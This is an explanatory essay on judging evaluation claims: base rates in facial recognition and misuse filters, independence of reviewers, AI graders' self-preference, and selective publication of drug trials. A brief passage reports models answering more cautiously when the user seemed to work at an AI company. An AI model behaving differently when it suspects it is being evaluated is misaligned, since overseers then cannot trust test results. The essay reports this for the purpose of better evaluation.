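The rule of three gives different answers for different denominators. In November 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tried live face recognition on ferry passengers at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports about 7,500 faces, no false alerts, and a target false alert rate of at most 0.1%. Since 3/7,500 is 0.04%, the trial showed that the system met its target per face, but it showed almost nothing about precision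 because it led to only two interventions. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) includes a deployment that lasted 11 minutes and produced a single alert, which was correct.

The target was also undemanding. If the Met had falsely flagged 0.1% of faces, it would have had about 3,100 false alerts in its 3.1 million scans. With the same 2,067 true alerts, 40% of all its alerts would have been correct.

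Zero successes can also put an upper limit on a rate. The railway trial produced no true alerts among half a million passengers, which puts the rate of true alerts at no more than about 0.0006% per face. If false alerts occurred at the Met's rate of 0.0003%, precision was at most about two-thirds. The trial therefore suggests a precision well below the Met's, though its one false alert could not show that by itself.

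All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that future conditions match past ones, and that somebody would have noticed an error. For example, an officer who doubts a match and lets the person walk on never finds out whether the match was false.

### A claim of no bias that rests on seven errors

The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's software in a study published in 2023. The laboratory used a long watchlist to get enough data on errors, and the London and Cardiff video that it later reused to test Corsight's software. It found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 and above. At 0.58 and 0.56, where there were more false positives, the software falsely matched significantly more black people than white or Asian people.

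The Met concluded that the system was free of bias at the settings it uses. Pete Fussey disputed this, saying that the conclusion rested on "just seven false matches" (*Guardian*, cited in Biometric Update), which are too few to rule out bias.

Suppose that two equally large groups walk past the cameras equally often, and that the system makes seven false matches. If it treats the groups alike, a split of six to one or worse happens by chance about 12.5% of the time, so only a split of seven to nil is significant at the usual 5% level. Now suppose that members of one group are three times as likely to get a false match. All seven errors would fall on that group only about 13% of the time, so the test would miss the bias in about seven cases out of eight.

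The laboratory recorded no false positives at 0.64, the threshold the Met normally uses. When a test records no errors for either of two groups, they look equal even if their true error rates differ. The bias may disappear at high thresholds, or errors may become too rare for the test to detect it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* nevertheless cites the study as having found the system "balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at these settings.

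The same caution applies to the system's critics. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, and the Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if the share was half, and about 0.2% of the time if it was 30%. Almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards with a larger black population than the London average, according to South West Londoner, but that doesn't establish the share among the people scanned. Ten errors are too few to measure a bias precisely or to rule one out.

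### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Every figure so far describes the alerts. The forces' totals leave out people on the watchlist who walked past unrecognised, and a force could avoid false alerts by setting the threshold so high that nothing matched. Counting misses requires a test in which people known to be on the watchlist walk past the cameras. In two such tests, Corsight's software had hit rates of 89% and 50.7%.

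British police had to choose between the two kinds of error when they searched the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photos. An investigator submits a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns possible matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a National Physical Laboratory review in September 2024 found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and those aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

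That drop could be a serious loss or hardly any loss. Suppose that, in every 100 searches, 50 of the 56 with a possible match had included the right person, and 14 still did at the higher threshold. The police would have lost 36 real leads. But if only 15 of the 56 had included the right person, and 13 still did, the police would have lost two real leads and avoided 40 that pointed only to innocent people. The council's figures are consistent with both cases, because they count right and wrong leads together.

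Later tests suggest that false positives were common for some groups. POST cites a false positive rate of 9.9% for black women at a threshold of 0.8, and Wilding and Boffey report that at certain settings the rate for black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. The Home Office said that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

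### Filters for dangerous prompts

AI companies face the same arithmetic with far rarer targets. Many of them run a misuse filter, a program that checks users' prompts, and often the model's answers, for attempts to get help with something like a biological weapon. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of such prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of 10 million prompts:

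| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100 prompts) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (9,999,900 prompts) | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Of about 10,095 flags, 95 are correct, so the precision is just under 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of its original value.

The developer can make this filter look almost perfect by testing it on 1,000 dangerous prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag 950 of the first group and one of the second, for a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher because half of the test prompts are dangerous, not because the filter has changed. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because dangerous prompts are so rare in real traffic that a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

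The test set would also be too small to establish the false positive rate. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 1,000 harmless prompts is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless prompts without an error. The prompts would have to include hard ones, such as a virology student's homework questions, because a filter that only has to tell requests about weapons from requests for recipes will rarely make a mistake.

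Some system cards report both kinds of error. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reports that the model responded harmlessly to about 98.4% of prompts that break the company's rules and refused 0.07% of harmless prompts. These figures describe the model's answers instead of a separate filter's flags, but the same formula roughly applies. If one prompt in 1,000 breaks the rules, about 58% of refusals are justified. If one in 100,000 does, the figure is 1.4%. The card correctly measures the two rates on separate sets of prompts, but readers have to guess what share of real prompts break the rules.

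*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, also reports a filter's false alarms on real traffic. The filter cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4% on artificial test prompts, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, about one in 400 of those extra refusals would be justified. The paper's best-known result came from an earlier version, which withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but, as the researchers acknowledged, refused far too many harmless requests. The resistance to human attacks and the 0.38-point increase were measured on different versions, so together they don't describe any filter that was tested.

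### When low precision is acceptable

Doctors accept precision not much higher than 1%, even though that figure sounds useless. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman, Arao and colleagues, 2017) found that American radiologists called back about 12% of women after a routine breast scan, and that 4.4% of those called back had cancer. The others had another scan and a week of worry. Most people would consider that acceptable for the sake of finding the cancers early.

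Acting on flags is worthwhile if the correct ones do more good in total than the wrong ones do harm. At 1% precision, 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, so a correct flag has to do more than 99 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. A misuse filter can meet that standard if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower and more careful check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes such an arrangement, in which a fast program picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model then examines them. If a second check kept 95% of the 95 dangerous prompts in the table and 1% of the 10,000 harmless ones, precision would rise from 1% to about 47%. If the company instead suspended every flagged user's account without a second check, it would punish about 100 innocent people for each guilty one.

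The second check only helps if people carry it out well, and they don't always. In the Met's 2019 trials, officers screened out 16 of the 42 matches before approaching anyone, and still had the wrong person in nearly two-thirds of their stops. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an official inspection of retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches, which are made after a crime. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some made too few other enquiries before acting. A low threshold on the national database is much easier to defend if a match leads to a check of the suspect's whereabouts than if it leads to an arrest.

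Wrong flags also affect some people much more than others. The Met said it did not stop four of the ten people its system wrongly flagged, and that officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the system misidentified in February 2024, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's policy in court and lost.

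Precision also leaves out the number of people affected. British Transport Police had a precision of zero and wrongly flagged one person, while the Met had a precision of 99.5% and wrongly flagged ten. But the Met's scans led to 962 arrests, while the British Transport Police scans had found nobody.

### Finding the missing denominator

An error rate far below 0.1% is a reason to check what the developer divided by. If the report gives the number of people screened, the reader can multiply it by the rate to get the number of false alarms, then compare that with the total number of flags. If that total is missing, a count of arrests or confirmed cases gives a minimum number of correct flags, as in Croydon. Without either the total or such a count, the reader can't estimate precision, however many faces or prompts the report covers.

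A claim of zero errors, or of no significant difference between groups, should come with the count it rests on. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of trials shows how high an error rate the test could have missed. For a comparison between groups, the relevant count is the number of errors, so a study with millions of scans but only seven false matches has little data for comparing false match rates.

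The false positive rate and the detection rate should come from the same version of the product at the same threshold. If the report gives only one of them, the developer may have improved it by making the other worse. If half of the test cases are targets, the reader should ignore the reported precision and recalculate it with a realistic base rate, for which a rough guess is often enough. If the false positive rate is higher than the share of real targets in the population, most of the flags will be wrong, even if the product catches every target.

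## Choosing who reviews the results

Most buyers don't have time to recalculate a developer's figures, so they rely on someone else to check them. Many developers therefore bring in an outside reviewer and advertise the result as independent. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others, depending on who appoints them, who pays them, what they can see, and who can edit or block their findings. The reviewer also needs to know enough to spot a bad test.

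### Three reviewers who are hard to classify

The three invented reviewers below each pass some of these checks and fail others:

| | Unpaid friend | Paid expert | Expert shown finished results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Developer | Developer | Public body |
| Who pays | Nobody | Developer, in advance | Public body |
| Access | Whole test | Whole test | Final figures only |
| Freedom to publish | Unclear | Complete | Complete |
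| Competence | Low | High | High |

A friend who reviews a developer's results has no financial conflict to declare, but may not want to embarrass the developer and may not notice what the test left out. Two of Clearview's panellists worked unpaid, and both came to the company through people they knew.

The paid expert is probably the most useful of the three, even though she looks worst on a disclosure form. She keeps the fee whatever she finds, and the developer can't stop her from publishing. Her only remaining incentive to please the developer is the hope of being hired again, which could make her lenient if she makes her living from such work.

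The third expert has no ties to the developer but can only check the arithmetic. If the developer dropped 100 difficult cases before calculating the score, the expert could not tell from the final figures.

Developers can distort a result by choosing the reviewer, even when every candidate is honest. Suppose that half of qualified reviewers are strict and pass 10% of bad products, while the other half are lenient and pass 60%. Both kinds pass 95% of good products. A buyer who initially gives a product a 50% chance of being good should be about 73% confident in it after a pass from a randomly assigned reviewer. If developers always pick a lenient reviewer, the buyer should be only about 61% confident after a pass.

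### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements change what reviewers report comes from an experiment on factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this two-year experiment, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

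The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often reported readings they had not taken.

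The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system and left the rest under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Plant chooses the auditor | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Pay | Plant pays a negotiated price | Central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
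| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees with accuracy |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor. Near the end of the second year, they also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

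Under the old system, the auditors' reports differed greatly from the colleges' measurements. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements.

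The new system cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly five points. If auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, a reading over the limit had about a 65% chance of passing under the old system and a 14% chance under the new one. A legal reading was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to pass as an illegal one under the old system, and about 7 times as likely under the new one. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

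Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported readings within the limits 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. These firms used the same people, with the same training, under both, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the readings of a few extremely dirty plants under the old system shrinks the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Those plants also risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. In its own inspections, the regulator responded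 to readings above ten times the limit with a closure warning or a power disconnection more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings just over the limit.

The new system introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so it is unclear from this experiment how much each would have achieved alone. The accuracy bonus came a year later, and reported pollution at those plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

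Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, a well-paid auditor can still write whatever the plant wants. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. A company that adopts only one of these changes, such as paying its reviewers through a neutral fund, can't assume it will get Gujarat's results. It also helps that pollution readings are easier to repeat than judgements about the safety of a drug or an AI model.

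### Investigators with ties to the manufacturer

Drug researchers often take consultancy or speaking fees from the company whose drug they are testing. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 drug trials published in 2013, chosen at random from leading medical journals. It looked for payments to each trial's first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. Of the 132 trials with such a tie, 78% had a positive result, compared with 52% of the 63 trials without one.

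After Ahn and colleagues adjusted for company funding, the odds of a positive result were still 3.6 times as high when an investigator had a tie (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). Companies often fund the trials that these researchers run, so funding might otherwise have explained the association. Adjusting for trial size, the comparator and several other features made little difference.

This association doesn't show that the payments caused the results. Companies may seek out the best researchers and give them the most promising drugs, or leave more of their failed trials unpublished. *The ties that bind*, an editorial published with the study, notes that earlier research on trial authors' ties had reached conflicting conclusions. The guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) treats a conflict of interest as a risk of undue influence, not a sign of wrongdoing, which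 fits this evidence.

Ahn and colleagues also searched the web, other publications and payment databases for ties that the trial reports did not mention. They found such ties for 34 more investigators, about 15% of all those with ties, and all 34 had had the chance to disclose them. A disclosure statement that lists no ties is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems.

### A weapons scanner with two reports

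Evolv, an American company, sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons on people walking into stadiums and schools. In a March 2022 report, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, rated the scanner 2.84 out of 3. An Evolv vice-president described the testers as a "trusted, fully independent third party".

There was also a private version, which gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even 22% would matter to a school.

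The trade publication IPVM had obtained the private report and more than 1,000 pages of documents, many of them emails between Evolv and NCS4, and shared the report with the BBC. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the test, which two sources said cost about $20,000, and sponsored luncheons listed at $10,000 each. The published report mentioned no payment. Evolv drafted the scoring criteria and sent the final version the day before the test. It then worked through at least 14 drafts of the report, during which the report lost more than half its pages.

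The deleted material included an overall detection rate of 53% for knives, the scanner's complete failure to detect certain knives, and comments from the evaluators urging Evolv to be open about such results. The criteria also made the scanner look better, because according to IPVM they gave far more weight to features such as working lights than to finding weapons. A product that scored 3.0 on nine items and 1.3 on the tenth would still average 2.83.

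Evolv and NCS4 dispute parts of this account. Evolv said it had only commented and asked questions, had never requested changes to scores, and believed that publishing weaknesses would help attackers. NCS4 said that Evolv's tracked changes were feedback, that the evaluators approved any changes to their comments, and that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". But IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked, a day before publication, whether one of the scores could be deleted, though NCS4 kept it.

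The security argument has some merit, since an attacker could use a list of knives that get through. But it doesn't justify publishing the good average without a warning that knife detection was poor. A sentence advising buyers to ask for the restricted knife results would have given them what they needed without telling attackers which knives get through.

The evaluators seem to have done their job. They recorded the misses and wanted buyers to know about them. Evolv's influence over the criteria and the published text was enough to make the test look good without corrupting the evaluators.

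Evolv has since had other organisations test the scanner. Its website says that customers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see a 2024 report by Metrix NDT, a testing company Evolv hired. According to Silicon UK, Metrix told the BBC that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system" and that its remit did not include judging the results.

### Who tests frontier AI models

Outside organisations that test the most capable AI models include nonprofits such as METR and Transluce, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, so the developer has a lot of influence over who tests it, for how long and with what access.

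The terms given to outside testers have varied a lot. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside testers only days for testing, after allowing six months for GPT-4. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 that month, it described the time as relatively short and said it had used only simple harnesses. For GPT-5 in August, METR got much more access, including the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report, a condition METR disclosed.

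Reviewers' funding has also drawn criticism. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Epoch AI, a research institute, faced stronger objections over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed the funding only when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open.

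In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

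These terms are better than Evolv's arrangement with NCS4 on both access and publication, but critics told Krywko that the terms still leave Anthropic too much influence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected to the right to redact and warned that evaluators who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also wants auditors to be able to talk to staff, because he thinks a million documents can be as useless as none. Auditors with that access will inevitably get to know the people they audit, which creates some risk of capture. Rotating the evaluators might reduce the risk, but some of the knowledge they build up would be lost.

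Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer can get misleading results if the model changes its answers depending on who is asking. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average, but evaluators working from a company's office may need to hide their location from the model.

### What happens to the findings

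The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked at what companies did after outsiders found problems. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. They classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and credited to the finding.

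The 86% of risks counted as having no company response may include some that a company fixed quietly or without mentioning who had found them. Outsiders can't tell whether a company quietly fixed a problem or left it unfixed. The researchers also traced policy responses to 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, and only one involved binding action.

In Gujarat, accurate reports led the worst polluters to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Most AI evaluators have no comparable enforcement to back up their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

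Several proposals from September 2026 would change who does the testing. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokerage firms fund that authority, but they cannot hire a different one if they dislike its findings, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body built the same way would, like the Gujarat reform, keep companies from choosing the testers they pay for. Much of that benefit would be lost if the companies could choose the body's leaders or leave when they wanted.

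OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would require leading AI companies to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk proposed that rival companies test one another's models. A rival has the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on a competitor that will soon test the rival's own model.

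When the government tests a model, the company doesn't choose the reviewer, but the public may still not know how the model was judged. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes an undisclosed US framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release. After the group Protect Democracy sued, the government handed over 132 pages, which in Marcus's view revealed the framework only "very partly". Buyers can learn very little from the fact that a model passed if the requirements are secret.

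### The companies' reasons for limiting access

AI companies have good reasons to be careful about access. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the company's safeguards. Tests on biological weapons can produce dangerous instructions, and records of real use contain customers' private conversations. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a practical tension between giving evaluators the access they need and protecting proprietary systems. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them.

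Outsiders can also run a model badly because, as OpenAI points out in its advice on third-party evaluations, so much depends on the harness. Testers who refuse all help from the developer may underestimate the model, but if they accept the developer's whole setup, they may just repeat the developer's test.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sees outside tests as a supplement to companies' own. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside tests can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise "in appropriate contexts". If a company decides which contexts are appropriate, it can ask for confirmation only where it expects to get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for more rigorous outside assessment that covers companies' safety and security practices, which a test of the finished model would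 largely miss.

Security can justify vetting evaluators, making them work on the company's premises and removing dangerous details from their reports, but it doesn't justify letting the company approve their conclusions. Testing periods are short mostly because companies want to release models before their rivals do.

### AI models that grade their own developer's models

Many AI tests, such as writing a helpful reply or politely refusing a dangerous request, have no answer key, so someone has to judge the results. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI model as the grader. When the grader comes from the same company as the model being tested, the developer has built its own reviewer and written the reviewer's instructions.

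An AI model used as a grader may favour its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. The bias is difficult to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings as a measure of quality and tested whether nine AI graders, scoring more than 5,000 answers, rated their own higher than their quality warranted. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family, so using a different model from the same company doesn't solve the problem.

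*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified, because their answers were more often correct. But when a strong model had answered a question wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Having the grader reason at length before deciding reduced this bias. Both papers tested models that are now old, so the bias may be much larger or smaller in current graders.

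A small grading bias can decide which of two similar models appears better. Suppose people judge two models equally good, so each wins half of 1,000 comparisons. If the grader wrongly reverses one in ten of its own model's losses, that model wins 55% of the time. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the lead looks statistically significant, and running more comparisons would make it look more certain without removing the bias.

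Removing the models' names may not help much, because a grader can recognise its own style. A better check is to have people regrade a random sample of the answers without seeing the grader's scores, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The developer then reports how often the people and the grader disagree, and which model the disagreements favour. Using graders from several rival companies also helps, although they may share some biases, such as favouring long answers.

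### Signs of a convenient reviewer

If a report calls a review "independent" without describing the arrangements, readers have reason to ask about them. A useful report states who chose and paid the reviewer, and whether the reviewer expects more work from the company. If the report doesn't mention payment, the reviewer's website may still list testing as a service to manufacturers, as NCS4's website began doing after IPVM asked about it.

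Readers can check whether the report says the reviewer could publish without the developer's approval. Developers often check drafts for factual errors, which is reasonable, but the report should disclose this and explain any cuts. A report that gives a high overall score but no results for an advertised feature is suspicious, particularly if a longer version is covered by a confidentiality agreement. A buyer can ask to read that version before signing a contract.

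The dates of the review and the description of access show what the reviewer could have found. A reviewer who arrived after the test had finished could not have changed which cases went into it, and one who had three days and one harness could not have searched a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities. The reviewer should also have tested this kind of product before, because a judge or a famous mathematician may be honest and still not know which test is missing.

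If an AI model graded the results, the report should name that model and its developer, include the grading instructions, and show how often its grades matched those of human graders. If the same company made the grader and the winning model, and the lead is only a few points, readers should treat the comparison as a tie until someone else has graded it.

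## Reporting only the successes

A developer can hire an honest reviewer and still mislead readers by publishing only the results it likes. It can leave a failed study unpublished, or change which outcome counts as success after the study has begun. It can test many versions of a product and publish only the best score, or drop a test from its reports once the product starts doing badly on it. Every number it publishes may be correct, so readers can spot the problem only if they know what else the developer measured.

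### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an unusually complete record of drug trials because it receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, and a company seeking approval for a new drug must submit the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared this record with what doctors could read in journals about 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

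A trial counts as positive here if the FDA judged that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the primary outcome, which is the main measure the company had named in advance. The effect is the drug's average advantage over the placebo, in standard deviations of patients' scores.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive | 37 | 15 |
| Not positive | 37 | 15 |
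| Not positive, and published that way | 4 | 7 |
| Not positive, but published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not positive, and unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Half of the older drugs' trials were positive, but 47 of the 51 that reached a journal looked positive. In 2008 the researchers counted 48 because they classed one trial differently. The older drugs still beat the placebo in the full record, but their advantage looked about a third larger in the journals than it was. Some drugs gained much more than others. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses the 2008 data, notes that every fluoxetine trial was published, while two-thirds of the bupropion trials were not. Oostrom attributes part of the advantage that psychiatric drugs show in their makers' own trials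 to missing results like these.

### What improved for the newer drugs

Companies openly reported 47% of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Journal articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journal articles matched the FDA's files on every trial.

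Most of the remaining problem came from one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, and two were positive. Those two appeared in journals and the other five did not, so a doctor who read everything published on the drug would have seen only positive results. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's files.

Turner and colleagues think that public registration probably explains much of the improvement. Leading medical journals announced their registration requirement in 2004, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Their list of the 30 newer trials fits this explanation. All 22 trials listed with a registry number were published in a journal, though two were presented misleadingly, while six of the eight without a number remained unpublished. But those eight trials may have been older, from a time when hiding a failure was more acceptable.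 The researchers also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed companies' behaviour without any new rules. The US government has enforced the 2007 law weakly, leaving over $5 billion in fines uncollected.

Four drugs are a small sample, and the size of the remaining exaggeration depends on the choice of doses. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers included only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

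Companies share responsibility for missing studies with journals, which can reject dull results. More than 300 journals now offer Registered Reports, in which, before anyone collects data, the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study. Few major medical journals had adopted them by 2022.

### Changing what counts as success

The two newer trials that were published as if positive both tested desvenlafaxine, and the FDA judged each of them unsuccessful. The published article pooled them and changed the planned method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. With the planned method, the pooled effect was 0.10 (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28), so the drug might have done nothing. The article did report each trial's non-significant results, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

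Such a change works because a trial usually measures many outcomes. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of significantly beating a placebo on any one outcome. If a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%, chance of beating the placebo on at least one. Real outcomes tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure, but a company that can pick its main outcome after the trial still has a good chance of finding a success. Naming the main outcome in advance is supposed to prevent this.

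Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had named in advance. Over several weeks in 2015 and 2016, the team compared every new trial report in five leading medical journals with the trial's earlier plan or registry entry. All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines that require researchers to disclose and explain any change of outcome. Of 67 reports, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

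The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* printed the letters it received, but its editors warned readers not to treat the project's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality. They argued that registry entries are often incomplete and that a trial's full protocol is a better guide. This is a fair point about individual trials, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a publicly available protocol written before the trial. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues found that some of the trials' researchers thought it acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had started, while others argued that readers should trust them.

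The project covered all trials in the five journals, regardless of who funded them, and did not establish how many of the changes made the treatment look better. Some were probably harmless, since peer reviewers sometimes ask for an extra outcome. The project does show that registration alone won't stop outcome switching, because someone also has to compare each article with its registry entry.

### The best of many attempts

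A developer can also keep the test and the outcome fixed, try many versions of its product, and publish the highest score. This inflates the result in the same way as publishing the best of ten runs of one product, and the excess grows with the number of versions. For N equally good versions whose scores have random errors with standard deviation σ:

expected best score = true score + e(N) × σ

The table below gives e(N) for normally distributed errors. The last column applies these values to a benchmark of 500 questions on which every version's true accuracy is 80%, so the standard deviation of a single score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

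| Versions tested | e(N) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.8% |
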